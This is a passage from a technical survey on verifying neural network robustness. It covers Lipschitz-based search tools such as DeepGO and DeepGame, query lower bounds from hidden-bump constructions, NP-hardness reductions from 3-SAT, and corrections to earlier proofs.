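Ruan and colleagues conclude that the running time depends on the number of inputs varied and not on the size of the network, which is only partly right. For given L, D and ε, the bound on the number of evaluations doesn't depend on the number of neurons, and in the first experiment the 1,000-neuron network took only 1.8 seconds, less than either of the 500-neuron ones. But each evaluation is a full run of the network, which takes longer for a larger one. The Lipschitz constant can also grow with the network, and the simplest upper bound on it, the product of the layers' constants, can grow exponentially with depth. The DeepGO times for the two-input networks differ by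 a factor of almost 40, although n, D and ε were the same for all of them. And replacing exponential growth in the number of neurons with exponential growth in the number of inputs helps only if few inputs vary. Ruan and colleagues point out that networks have more neurons than inputs, but their example, the 2012 image network AlexNet, still has about 150,000 inputs.

### When the search estimates its own constant

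Everything so far assumed a valid L. DeepGO can use a constant computed from the weights, but to save time, Ruan and colleagues also propose updating it during the search. They take the steepest slope between neighbouring measured points and multiply it by a factor η slightly above 1. They argue that this doesn't compromise convergence, because the estimate exceeds the smallest valid constant in the limit as the measured points fill the interval.

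However, the search stops after finitely many points, and the slopes between them may all be much smaller than the steepest slope of m. Suppose m(0) = 1, m(1) = 1.2 and η = 1.5. The estimated constant is 0.3, and the first tip has height 1.1 − 0.15 = 0.95. This is within 0.05 of the lowest measured value, so with ε = 0.1 the search stops immediately and reports a minimum of at least 0.95. If m dips to −1 near x = 0.7, that bound is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the two measurements. An estimate that is too low also makes the search stop sooner, before it collects the points that would correct the estimate.

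A better way of estimating L from observed slopes would not fix this. Bouttier and colleagues note that without some prior quantitative knowledge of how smooth the function is, no algorithm can take ε as input and stop with a guaranteed answer, because any finite set of points can miss a spike that is tall and narrow enough. A DeepGO certificate based on observed slopes therefore depends on the assumption that those slopes were representative. A proven upper bound on L removes this assumption, but it usually means a larger constant and more evaluations.

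*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) reports tests that show the problem. Its tool, DeepAgn, uses the same nested search and running estimate. DeepAgn needs only the network's confidence values, and it also handles recurrent networks, which process sequences. With the constant fixed at 0.1, it reported a false safe radius. At 1 and above, the radius was correct, and larger constants only slowed the search. But a user who sees only confidence values can't tell whether a given constant is large enough.

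In the same experiments, the running time grew exponentially with the number of pixels varied, so Zhang and colleagues varied only a few inputs in their two case studies. For an audio classifier that takes 8,000 numbers as input, they varied seven and reported a maximum safe radius of 0.1591, which applies only to changes in those seven numbers. For a network that reads scanned words, they varied six pixels.

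### DeepGame: bounds from both sides

Instead of varying a few inputs, a method can vary all of them and accept whatever bounds the search has reached when time runs out. Wu and colleagues did this with DeepGame, which treats the grid around an image as a game tree. One player picks a group of pixels, and the other changes a value within it by one grid step. Both try to reach a misclassified image as close to the original as possible.

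Two different algorithms play the game. Monte Carlo tree search tries out random sequences of moves, concentrating on those that have worked well so far. Every misclassified image it finds gives an upper bound on the safe radius. The lower bound comes from A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* always continues from the image with the smallest sum of two numbers: the distance already covered, and an estimate of the distance still to go. Wu and colleagues use the radius that a single evaluation certifies as the estimate. No misclassified image can be closer than that, so the estimate is never too high and A* can't overlook a nearer one on the grid. Once A* has explored every grid image up to some distance without finding a misclassification, that distance is a lower bound for the grid. (Extending it to the images in between requires the spacing condition, which rarely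 holds near a decision boundary.)

Both bounds can only improve with time, but they may stay far apart. For the handwritten "4" from before, with every pixel free to change, the upper bound was still almost 240 times the lower one. Each step of the Monte Carlo search typically took minutes. The A* steps took minutes at first and up to hours once the tree had grown. To test the effect of dimension, Wu and colleagues divided the same image into ten groups of pixels and allowed more and more groups to change, using the same number of search steps each time. The gap between the bounds widened as they added groups.

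The bounds came closer together for a second problem, which Wu and colleagues call feature robustness. The first player works against the second by picking the group of pixels that is hardest to exploit. Alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs, computes the lower bound by skipping moves that can't affect the result. For a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, three rounds lowered the upper bound from 2.38 to 1.75, with a lower bound of 0.48. But the photograph was again divided into ten groups, and each search looked for changes within only one group.

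### Problems with only a few parameters

Some properties involve only a few varying quantities. Rotating an image changes almost every pixel, but all the changes depend on one angle. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this to verify robustness to rotation, scaling, shearing and translation. They sample each pixel's brightness at random settings of the transformation and fit straight-line bounds above and below the samples. The bounds may fail between samples, so they use a Lipschitz search to find the largest violation over the whole parameter range. The search splits the range, bounds the violation on each piece using one evaluation and a Lipschitz constant for each parameter, and discards pieces that can't contain the largest violation. They then shift the lines by that violation plus the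 search's error, which makes the bounds valid over the whole range.

The search is one-dimensional for a rotation and two-dimensional for a rotation combined with shearing, and it does not involve the network. Its constants are proven bounds because they come from the formula for interpolating between pixels. A white-box verifier called Venus then checks the network on every image whose pixels stay within the linear bounds. This second stage has more dimensions because each pixel can vary within its own bounds.

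Batten and colleagues tested rotations of up to 10 degrees on 50 images of digits with a small convolutional network. They verified 48% of the images with two line segments per bound, up from 20% with one, taking about 17 minutes per image on average. For a six-layer network and rotations of up to 15 degrees, they verified 2% of the images and found counterexamples for 32%, leaving about two thirds undecided. Splitting the range into small pieces helps. On another network, they certified 92.9% of images for a 30-degree rotation using ten pieces of 3 degrees each. But the verifier has to run once per piece, and the number of pieces multiplies when the transformation has more parameters.

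*DIRECT*, a search method from 1993, works without a Lipschitz constant, and *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) adapts it to geometric changes. DIRECT keeps splitting every region that would be the most promising for some possible value of L. This finds the minimum in the limit, but a guarantee after finitely many steps requires some other fact about how fast the margin can change, for the reason Bouttier and colleagues give.

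Controllers are the other natural case, since the state of a physical system is often only a few numbers. Badings and colleagues, whose logarithmic certificates reduced the constants involved, also replaced the uniform grid with an adaptive one that starts with coarse cells. If the condition fails in a cell only because of the allowance for unseen points, the verifier splits the cell, into smaller pieces when the shortfall is larger. If the condition fails at the cell's centre, splitting can't help, so the verifier adds the centre to the training data as a counterexample. The Lipschitz constants are proven upper bounds, so the certificates don't depend on an estimate.

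With two state variables, training and verifying a certificate for a success probability of 99.9999% took between 42 and 175 seconds on average, depending on the system. One system with three variables took about seven and a half minutes at that probability, while another reached 99.99% but not 99.9999% within the 30-minute limit. For a system with four variables, Badings and colleagues lowered the target to 99.99% and allowed 90 minutes, and five of the ten runs succeeded.

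## Can any method that only queries the network do better?

Adaptive methods save evaluations on some functions, but no method can save them on all functions if it uses only L and the network's outputs on inputs it chooses. The proof is short and holds for any rule for choosing those inputs.

### A bump between the queries

Suppose we run a black-box method on a network whose margin is ε everywhere in the box. Every query returns ε, so the answers never favor searching one place over another.

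Let p = ⌊DL/(2ε)⌋, where L is a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm, and cut the box into pⁿ equal cells. Each cell is D/p wide, which is at least 2ε/L. If the method stops after fewer than pⁿ queries, some cell has no query in its interior. Call the centre of that cell c, and consider a second network with margin

m(x) = min(ε, L‖x − c‖∞).

This margin is zero at c, grows at rate L with the distance from c, and levels off at ε once the distance reaches ε/L. This forms a downward bump of depth ε, which fits inside the empty cell because the cell extends at least ε/L to either side of c. L is a valid Lipschitz constant for both networks.

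The method gets the same value, ε, from both networks at every query, so it must give the same answer for both. "Holds" is wrong for the second network, whose margin at c is not positive, and "violated" is wrong for the first. The method can therefore only answer "unknown" until it has made at least pⁿ queries.

Nesterov (2012) states the same result for minimisation in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*. On a box of width 1, any method that comes within ε of the minimum for every function with Lipschitz constant L needs at least (L/(2ε))ⁿ queries. He uses the term "resisting oracle" for giving uninformative answers and choosing the bad function afterwards. In the lecture notes *CO C1 Complexity bounds for global optimization*, Chen (2023) rounds the bound down to ⌊L/(2ε)⌋ⁿ and compares it with (⌊L/(2ε)⌋ + 2)ⁿ, the size of a grid of cell corners. The two numbers differ only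 by a constant factor if ε shrinks in proportion to L/n. For the earlier CIFAR-10 photograph, with L = 10, ε would be about 0.0001.

At a larger ε, the rounding greatly affects the result. With ε = 0.1, DL/(2ε) is 3.14, so the argument gives a minimum of 3ⁿ queries, while the grid of cell centres uses 4ⁿ. For five inputs, that is 243 queries against 1,024, and for the photograph the ratio is about 10³⁸⁴. At the same ε with L = 5, the argument gives a minimum of one query.

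Moving the bumps closes this gap. Let q = ⌈DL/(2ε)⌉ be at least 2, and space q possible centres evenly along each axis, with the first and last on the edges of the box. Neighbouring centres are then D/(q − 1) apart, which is more than 2ε/L because q − 1 is less than DL/(2ε). The qⁿ possible bumps therefore don't overlap, although the outer ones extend beyond the box. A method that makes fewer than qⁿ queries misses at least one of them.

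In the worst case, no black-box method can verify the network with fewer queries than the grid of cell centres, whose counts are in the earlier table. With L = 5, a bump could sit at any of the box's 2ⁿ corners, so the method has to query near every one.

Choosing points adaptively doesn't help here, since the grid fixes its points in advance. *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (Krieg, 2026) gives a more general version, which goes back to Wasilkowski and Novak. If a class of functions contains the average of any two of its members and the negative of each, fixing all the points in advance at most doubles the error of the best adaptive method. Functions with Lipschitz constant L form such a class.

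### The bump is a small network

The argument would matter less if only an enormous network could compute the bump. But a ReLU network can build it with about four neurons per input:

- Two neurons give each distance along an axis, since |xᵢ − cᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ) + ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ).
- Two more give the larger of two non-negative numbers, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b). Finding the largest of the n distances in knockout rounds takes n − 1 such comparisons.
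- One last neuron cuts the result off at ε, since min(ε, z) = ε − ReLU(ε − z).

For the photograph, this comes to about 12,300 neurons in 14 layers. The first layer's biases contain the centre c, but a black-box method can't read them.

*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) uses similar bumps to prove that the number of samples needed to reconstruct an unknown ReLU network to within ε at every input grows exponentially with n, even for adaptive and randomised methods. With 15 inputs, seven layers at most 45 neurons wide, no weight above 2, and ε = 1/1024, the number of samples exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The bound also grows exponentially with depth, because a deeper network with the same limit on its weights can contain steeper bumps. Fixing the Lipschitz constant removes the growth with depth but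 not the growth with n.

For the classes of functions that Krieg considers, the best method for approximating a function everywhere has at most twice the error of the best method for finding its minimum with the same number of queries. This is surprisingly close, since reconstructing a whole function sounds much harder. In both cases, the error comes from the values the function could take between the queried points.

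Narrow spikes also occur without anyone designing them. Berner and colleagues trained a network with one input on 1,000 samples of a rapidly oscillating function. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19. They then ran 8,640 experiments with one or three inputs, in which "student" networks learned to imitate "teacher" networks from samples. In the example they plot, the student's largest error is about ten times its average error, because the teacher has spikes between the samples. The teachers had random weights, though, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often trained image classifiers contain such spikes.

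### What random queries change

If a method picks its queries at random, we can't choose a position for the bump that the method is certain to miss, so we place the bump at random too, at one of the qⁿ possible centres. Each query touches at most one possible bump, so N queries find the real one with probability at most N/qⁿ. This probability is an average over all the positions, so for at least one fixed position the method's chance of finding the bump is also at most N/qⁿ.

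With eight inputs, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, a method needs at least 32,768 queries to have a 50% chance of finding the bump, half as many as the grid uses. With the photograph, the chance of finding it in a billion queries is less than 10⁻¹⁸⁴⁰.

Independent uniform sampling does much worse than this limit, because it leaves gaps in some places and samples others repeatedly. In the eight-input example, it takes about 11 million samples to have a 99% chance of touching a bump in a given corner. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, bound the size of the gaps. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point of the region lies within

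diameter · ((ln(N/δ) + n ln n)/N)^(1/n)

of one of N uniform samples. Apart from the logarithms, this distance shrinks like N^(−1/n), as the spacing of a grid does. Halving it takes about 2ⁿ times as many samples.

Malherbe and Vayatis also proposed LIPO, which draws inputs at random and uses the Lipschitz constant to skip any that cannot improve on the best value found so far. In *LIPO+*, Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) proved that methods in this family quickly come to resemble pure random search as the dimension grows. They formalised the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

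Each evaluation rules out very little of a high-dimensional box. Suppose L = 10, the box is 0.063 wide, and an evaluation gives a margin 0.2 above the lowest one so far. This rules out a cube 0.04 wide around the evaluated input. In eight dimensions, the cube fills at most about 3% of the box. In 3,072 dimensions, it fills at most about 10⁻⁶⁰¹ of the box, so LIPO almost never skips an input.

Krieg notes that earlier work had already shown that randomness doesn't help for Lipschitz functions. For the more general classes he studies, he proves that the gain is at most polynomial: for N of at least 50, the best deterministic method with 8N − 1 queries has at most 22,400·N² times the error of the best randomised method with N queries. The gain can be unlimited for some functions that jump and so have no Lipschitz constant. Suppose we know that a function equals some unknown constant everywhere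 except at finitely many points, where it is higher. A single random query then finds the minimum with probability 1, while no fixed number of deterministic queries is sure to find it.

Random queries can help estimate how much of the box is unsafe. If a million independent uniform samples all have positive margins, we can be 99% confident that fewer than five in a million of the inputs in the box are unsafe. (If a fraction f is unsafe, N samples all miss it with probability at most e^(−fN), which is 1% when f is 4.6/N.) This holds for any n and needs no Lipschitz constant. Berner and colleagues also point out that learning a network to a small average error takes only polynomially many samples. Guarantees like these may be enough for random disturbances. They give little protection against someone who searches for the bad inputs on purpose, and a bump in the photograph's box takes up far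 less than five millionths of it.

### How many queries a particular function needs

The worst-case bound concerns the least favourable function, and most functions are easier. Bachoc and colleagues, whose integral describes what a good adaptive method can achieve, also proved that no certified method can do much better. A certified method has to return, along with its answer, an error bound that is valid for every function with constant L. Let Lip(m) be the smallest Lipschitz constant of m, and suppose that the known constant L is larger. Then the number N of evaluations that the best certified method needs for m satisfies

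c · ∫ dx/(m(x) − m* + ε)ⁿ ≤ N ≤ C · ∫ dx/(m(x) − m* + ε)ⁿ,

where m* is the minimum and the integrals run over the box. C depends on the box, the norm and L, but not on m or ε. The other factor is

c = c′ · (1 − Lip(m)/L)ⁿ / (1 + ln(DL/ε)),

where c′ doesn't depend on m or ε either. In one dimension, the upper bound dates from 1991, and its extension to more dimensions had been an open problem since then.

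The lower bound comes from hiding a bump in m itself. Since m is no steeper than Lip(m), we can add a bump of slope L − Lip(m), and L is still a Lipschitz constant for the sum. Bachoc and colleagues consider many possible bumps in places where m is close to its minimum. A method that makes too few queries misses at least two of these places. It then can't distinguish m from the same function with a bump added or subtracted, and its answer is off by more than ε for at least one of those functions.

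When the margin is constant, the integral is (D/ε)ⁿ. Multiplying it by (L/2)ⁿ, one of the constants in the proof, gives (DL/(2ε))ⁿ, the grid count before rounding.

Now take a margin with a single sharp minimum at the centre x* of the box, m(x) = m* + s‖x − x*‖∞, with a slope s smaller than L. The inputs at distance between r and r + dr from x* fill a volume of n·2ⁿ·rⁿ⁻¹ dr, so the integral is

n·2ⁿ · ∫ rⁿ⁻¹/(sr + ε)ⁿ dr, from r = 0 to D/2.

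Where r is much larger than ε/s, the integrand is close to 1/(sⁿr), and integrating 1/r gives a logarithm, so for small ε the expression grows like n(2/s)ⁿ · ln(1/ε).

At distance r from the minimum, the margin is sr above m*, so one evaluation rules out everything within about sr/L of the point evaluated. The space to cover grows with r, but the space each evaluation covers grows in proportion. Each doubling of r therefore takes roughly the same number of evaluations, and halving ε adds only one more doubling at the inner end.

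With eight inputs, L = 2s and the same factor (L/2)ⁿ as before, halving ε adds about 1,400 evaluations, whereas for the constant function it multiplies the number of evaluations by 256. But the added number is n(L/s)ⁿ · ln 2, which still grows exponentially with n. With 3,072 inputs and L = 2s, (L/s)ⁿ alone is about 10⁹²⁵.

The formula is most useful for a fixed, small n, where it describes how the number of evaluations depends on ε and on the shape of the function. It is much less precise about how that number grows with n, because Bachoc and colleagues' lower bound contains an extra factor of 128⁻ⁿ. The hidden-bump argument gives much sharper numbers for high dimensions.

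### Why finding a minimum can be easy and certifying it hard

The gap between finding a minimum and certifying it is most extreme for a constant function, which takes one query to minimise and a full grid to certify. Bachoc and colleagues compare the two tasks for functions of any shape, using the DOO algorithm. Their bound for finding a nearly optimal input counts only the regions where the function is more than ε from its optimum, while their bound for certifying that input also counts the region within ε of the optimum. As the function gets flatter, the first bound shrinks and the second grows.

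Knowing the function in advance doesn't help. The lower bound applies even to someone who knows that a network's margin is constant and chooses the queries with that in mind. The queries must provide proof for a person who knows only L and the measured values, and that person must rule out every other function that fits them.

Verification has the same asymmetry, since a search may find a counterexample quickly but a proof of safety has to cover the whole box. For a network with constant margin v, such a proof takes at least ⌈DL/(2v)⌉ⁿ queries. Hein and Andriushchenko's ideal robust classifier is close to the worst case for black-box certification because its margin hardly varies inside the box while its global Lipschitz constant is large.

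*Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2023) extends the lower bound to settings where a coarse evaluation takes fewer resources than a precise one, as with computer simulations.

### Does it help to know the smallest constant exactly?

The factor (1 − Lip(m)/L)ⁿ in the lower bound measures how much room L leaves for a hidden bump. If L is twice the smallest Lipschitz constant, Lip(m), the factor is 2⁻ⁿ. If L is 10% larger than Lip(m), the factor is 11⁻ⁿ. If L equals Lip(m), the factor is zero and the lower bound disappears.

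Bachoc and colleagues show that in two or more dimensions, the number of evaluations needed can fall sharply in this case. Their example, restated as a minimisation problem, is m(x) = m(0) − L‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1. A query at the centre returns m(0), and the Lipschitz constant then implies that m can't be lower than m(0) − L anywhere in the ball. A second query, at any point on the surface, returns exactly m(0) − L. Two evaluations therefore find and certify the minimum, although the integral formula would require at least on the order of (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹. With one input, the formula remains a lower bound, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, even when L is the smallest constant.

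They treat knowing the smallest constant as a theoretical curiosity, since it is hard to imagine knowing it for an otherwise unknown function. Even that knowledge would not improve the worst case. Suppose again that every query returns ε and that the method has missed one of the qⁿ possible bumps. The margin could have a downward bump there, min(ε, L‖x − c‖∞), or an upward one, ε + ReLU(ε − L‖x − c‖∞). Both functions have a smallest Lipschitz constant of exactly L, and both equal ε at every query. But the minimum is zero with the downward bump and ε with the upward one, so the method still needs qⁿ queries to tell an unsafe network from a safe one.

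## Does reading the weights remove the difficulty?

The hidden-bump argument applies only to a verifier that can't read the weights. A white-box verifier can read the bump's centre c from the biases, run the network there once and get a margin of zero. The other network in the argument, whose margin is ε everywhere, is just as easy to verify, because its input weights can all be zero. Even interval bound propagation finds the exact minimum margin of both networks.

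A white-box verifier has all the information it needs from the start, so the difficulty of its task has to be measured by the computation needed to get the answer from the weights, not by the number of queries. Evidence that this computation is hard comes from constructions that turn another hard problem into a network with a small, known Lipschitz constant. A verifier that handled such networks quickly would also solve the other problem quickly. These results depend on a conjecture such as P ≠ NP, whereas the bound for black-box methods holds without one.

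### A formula turned into a network

Hardness proofs usually start from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is up to three literals joined by "or", and the formula is k clauses joined by "and". The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes at least one literal true in every clause. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete.

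To turn the formula into a function on the unit cube, let the input xᵢ range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The literal Xᵢ gets the value xᵢ, and its negation ¬Xᵢ gets 1 − xᵢ. Now define

f(x) = the minimum over all clauses of the maximum over the literals in the clause.

At a corner of the cube, every input is 0 or 1, and f is 1 if that assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise.

The Lipschitz constant of f is easy to find. If no input changes by more than t, no literal changes by more than t. The maximum or minimum of several numbers can't change by more than the numbers do, so f doesn't change by more than t either. Therefore 1 is a Lipschitz constant for f in the maximum norm. It is also the smallest one, because f coincides with a single literal near almost every point, and a literal has slope 1. For ReLU networks in general, though, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment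 and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing the smallest constant is NP-hard.

The maximum of f over the cube is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 1/2 if it isn't. f equals 1 at any corner that represents a satisfying assignment. Now suppose that f(x) > 1/2 at some x, and round each input to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. Every clause has a literal whose value at x is above 1/2. If that literal is Xᵢ, then xᵢ > 1/2, so xᵢ rounds to 1 and the literal is true. If it is ¬Xᵢ, then xᵢ < 1/2, so xᵢ rounds to 0 and the literal is again true. The rounded inputs therefore satisfy the formula. So if the formula is unsatisfiable, f can't exceed 1/2 anywhere, and it equals 1/2 at the centre of the cube, where every literal is 1/2.

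Any estimate that differs from the maximum by less than 1/4 is above 3/4 if the formula is satisfiable and below 3/4 if it is not. Computing such an estimate is therefore NP-hard, even though L is known exactly. If an error of 1/4 is allowed, the task becomes trivial, because 3/4 is always close enough.

The last step is to build f from ReLUs. The maxima work as they did for the bump, and since all the values are between 0 and 1, min(a, b) = ReLU(a) − ReLU(a − b). Two rounds of comparisons give the maximum in every clause, and further rounds then compare these maxima in pairs, keeping the smaller of each, until only the minimum is left. This takes about seven neurons per clause. A formula with 1,000 clauses becomes a network with about 7,000 neurons in 12 hidden layers, and a program can write down its weights almost as fast as it reads the formula.

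### The grid is a truth table

Three variables give eight possible clauses that contain each variable once, either plain or negated, from X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ to ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃. Every assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false. For example, setting all three variables to false fails only X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃. So the formula that joins all eight with AND is unsatisfiable, and the maximum of f is 1/2. If we replace X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ with a second copy of one of the other clauses, setting all the variables to false satisfies the formula, and f reaches 1 at (0, 0, 0).

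The cube has width D = 1, so with L = 1 and ε = 1/4 the grid needs q = 2 cells per axis. Each coordinate of a cell centre is either 1/4 or 3/4. At (1/4, 1/4, 1/4), the clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ equals 1/4, and every other clause equals 3/4 because it contains a negated variable. So at this centre f is 1/4 for the first formula and 3/4 for the second. At the other seven centres, f is 1/4 for both formulas.

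For every formula, each of the 2ⁿ cell centres corresponds to one truth assignment, and f is 3/4 there if the assignment satisfies the formula and 1/4 if it doesn't. Evaluating f on the grid amounts to trying every assignment.

Suppose the network's output must stay below 3/4, so the margin is m(x) = 3/4 − f(x). The minimum of m is −1/4 if the formula is satisfiable and 1/4 if it isn't. These networks are hard to verify even though the minimum margin is never close to zero, so allowing an ε-accurate answer instead of an exact one doesn't make the problem easy.

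Stretching f gives the same result for other values of L and D. The function D·L·f(x/D) on a box of width D has constant L, and its maximum is DL or DL/2. Suppose a procedure reports the highest value it has found and guarantees that the true maximum is at most ε higher. If ε is below DL/2, the reported value is above DL/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The problem therefore becomes NP-hard as soon as L exceeds 2ε/D, which is also where the grid goes from one cell to 2ⁿ. In the CIFAR-10 example, that value was about 3.19. (NP-hardness describes how the difficulty grows with the number of inputs. It doesn't mean that any particular network with 3,072 inputs is hard.)

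### How much the weights can save

NP-hardness alone doesn't rule out a running time like 2^√n, which would be far faster than a grid search. Ruling that out requires a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. A 3-SAT formula has at most about (2n)³ different clauses, so the size of its network is polynomial in n. If ETH holds, the time needed to approximate the maximum of f to within less than 1/4 grows exponentially, with an exponent proportional to n, even for methods that use the weights.

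A white-box verifier can still reduce the base of the exponential. It can read the 3-SAT clauses off the weights and solve them with a randomised algorithm that takes about 1.31ⁿ steps for n inputs. With 100 inputs, this takes about 5 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with 10³⁰ grid points. With 3,072 inputs, it takes about 10³⁶⁰ steps, compared with 10⁹²⁵ grid points. Reading the weights therefore saves a lot of work on these networks, but the number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

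### One hidden layer, and noise in every weight

The network for f gets deeper as the formula gets longer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) instead encodes a formula in a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. Three compute ReLU(ℓ − 1/2), one for each literal value ℓ in the clause, and each has output weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU(a − 1/3), where a is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1.

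At a corner of the cube, the first three ReLUs for a clause with t true literals add a total of t/3 to the output. If t is at least 1, the fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3. Every true clause therefore adds exactly 1/3 to the output, and a false clause adds nothing.

Inputs between 0 and 1 can't do better than the corners. The output can be rewritten as

(the sum over clauses of min(a, 1/3)) − V/3,

where V adds up, over every literal in the formula, the distance from its value to the nearest whole number. Now round all the inputs. A clause that is true after rounding adds 1/3, the most it could have added before. In a clause that is false after rounding, all three literals had values of at most 1/2, so their distances were equal to their values. Whatever such a clause added to the sum, V/3 deducted at least as much. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum is (k − u*)/3, where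 u* is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For the two eight-clause formulas above, it is 7/3 and 8/3.

The gap between these two values is only 1/3, while the Lipschitz constant can grow with the number of clauses, k. When the fourth ReLU of a clause is active, each literal has a net weight of 1/3 or −1/3. When it is inactive, the three values add up to at most 1, so at most one of them exceeds 1/2, and that one has weight 2/3. Either way, moving every input by at most t changes the clause's contribution by at most t, so the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most k in the maximum norm. With a gap of 1/3, the grid might need more and more cells per axis as k grows, so the difficulty could be due to the growing constant.

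Soltanalian avoids this by starting from a theorem of Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false, even if every formula is known to be one of these two types. The maximum is k/3 for the first type and at most 3k/10 for the second, so the gap is at least k/30. The gap and the bound on the Lipschitz constant both grow in proportion to k, so their ratio stays fixed. With ε = k/60, half the gap, the grid needs at most 30 cells per axis, however long the formula is.

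Soltanalian mentions an even simpler network, which gives each node of a graph an input and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges, using only two ReLUs per edge. Its maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two. Computing this number is another well-known NP-hard problem.

The larger gap also lets Soltanalian answer the objection that hard networks might be rare accidents that depend on weights lining up exactly, in which case a little random noise would make them easy to verify. The simplex method for linear programming behaves similarly. It can take exponentially long on specially designed problems but runs in polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to them. This type of study, where an adversary picks the problem and random noise then perturbs it, is called smoothed analysis.

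In Soltanalian's version, every weight and bias starts between −1 and 1 and receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. His bound on the largest resulting change in the output over all inputs averages at most about 0.009k, where k is the number of clauses in the formula. The maximum output is at least k/60, or about 0.017k, away from the threshold that separates the two types of formula. The noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−k/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 or more clauses. If an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on the noisy version of every network, there would be a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Most researchers consider that about as unlikely as P = NP.

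His numerical tests show why the gap has to grow with the network. He combined up to 128 copies of small networks built from the two eight-clause formulas and measured how much noise his bound could tolerate in half of the trials. When every copy contributed to the gap, the tolerated noise hardly changed, from 0.00115 for one copy to 0.00113 for 128. When only one copy contributed, the tolerated noise dropped to 0.0000085.

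These theorems are about worst-case networks. Soltanalian writes that his result doesn't predict how long verifiers take on trained networks, and that polynomial-time algorithms may still exist for networks with a fixed number of inputs, a special architecture or large margins produced by training. The construction of f also shows only worst-case hardness. Networks aren't trained to encode hard formulas, and how often trained networks are comparably hard to verify is an empirical question.

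### Errors in the first proofs

The claim that verification is NP-complete is older than these constructions. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired problems in two of the first published proofs. They extended the repair in their journal article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

In the first proof, published in *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues argue that the problem is in NP by taking a violating input as the evidence and checking it by running the network. The check is quick only if the input can be written with a reasonable number of digits, which they didn't prove. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the evidence. Once that list is fixed, the network is affine, and looking for a violating input is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Linear programming theory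 also guarantees that if a violating input exists, there is one with few enough digits, so the original argument works. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, since there are only 2ˢ lists for s ReLUs.

The second gap was in the proof of hardness, which also starts from 3-SAT and has to force every input to be close to 0 or 1. For a tolerance of 0.1, Katz and colleagues used the expression

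ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9),

which was meant to be between 0 and 0.1 only for inputs within 0.1 of 0 or 1. But at x = 0.2 it equals 0, and in fact it stays between 0 and 0.1 for every x from 0 to 1, so it doesn't exclude anything. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile fixed this part in a different way in an extended version of their paper.

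The repaired proof shows that verification remains NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. The proof of membership in NP works for every piecewise-linear activation. However, Sälzer and Lange ask whether the output can equal a particular number exactly, so their theorem is about exact verification. The function f shows that knowing L doesn't make an ε-accurate answer easier to get, a question their theorem leaves open.

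Ruan and colleagues, who developed DeepGO, studied verification with a known Lipschitz constant and claimed that it is NP-complete. The network in their proof represents "true" by positive numbers and "false" by negative ones. Sälzer and Lange object that adding can change a number's sign. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1. In the long version of the DeepGO paper, though, ReLUs remove all negative numbers before the network adds anything. The clearest mistake is in the last step, where Ruan and colleagues conclude that the formula is satisfiable exactly when the output can't reach zero. But the output is zero at every assignment that leaves a clause false, and most satisfiable formulas have such assignments.

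The construction works if we ask instead whether the output falls below zero anywhere. On the box from −1 to 1, its minimum is 0 for an unsatisfiable formula and at most −1 for a satisfiable one, and 3 is a Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. With this correction, the 2018 network already shows that knowing the constant doesn't make verification easy. The 2018 paper's proof of membership in NP has a more serious flaw. Its procedure guesses which inputs to vary and in what order, then runs nested searches, which the proof treats as polynomial work even though the number of runs they need grows exponentially with n.

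The NP-complete question is whether a violating input exists. The opposite question, whether the network is safe, is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) states for a general class of specifications. If every safe network had a proof of safety as short and easy to check as a violating input, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers consider unlikely. Replacing the box with a Euclidean ball doesn't make the problem easier. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, converts box problems into ball problems by adding layers in front of the network that map the ball onto the box.

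### Approximating the safe radius

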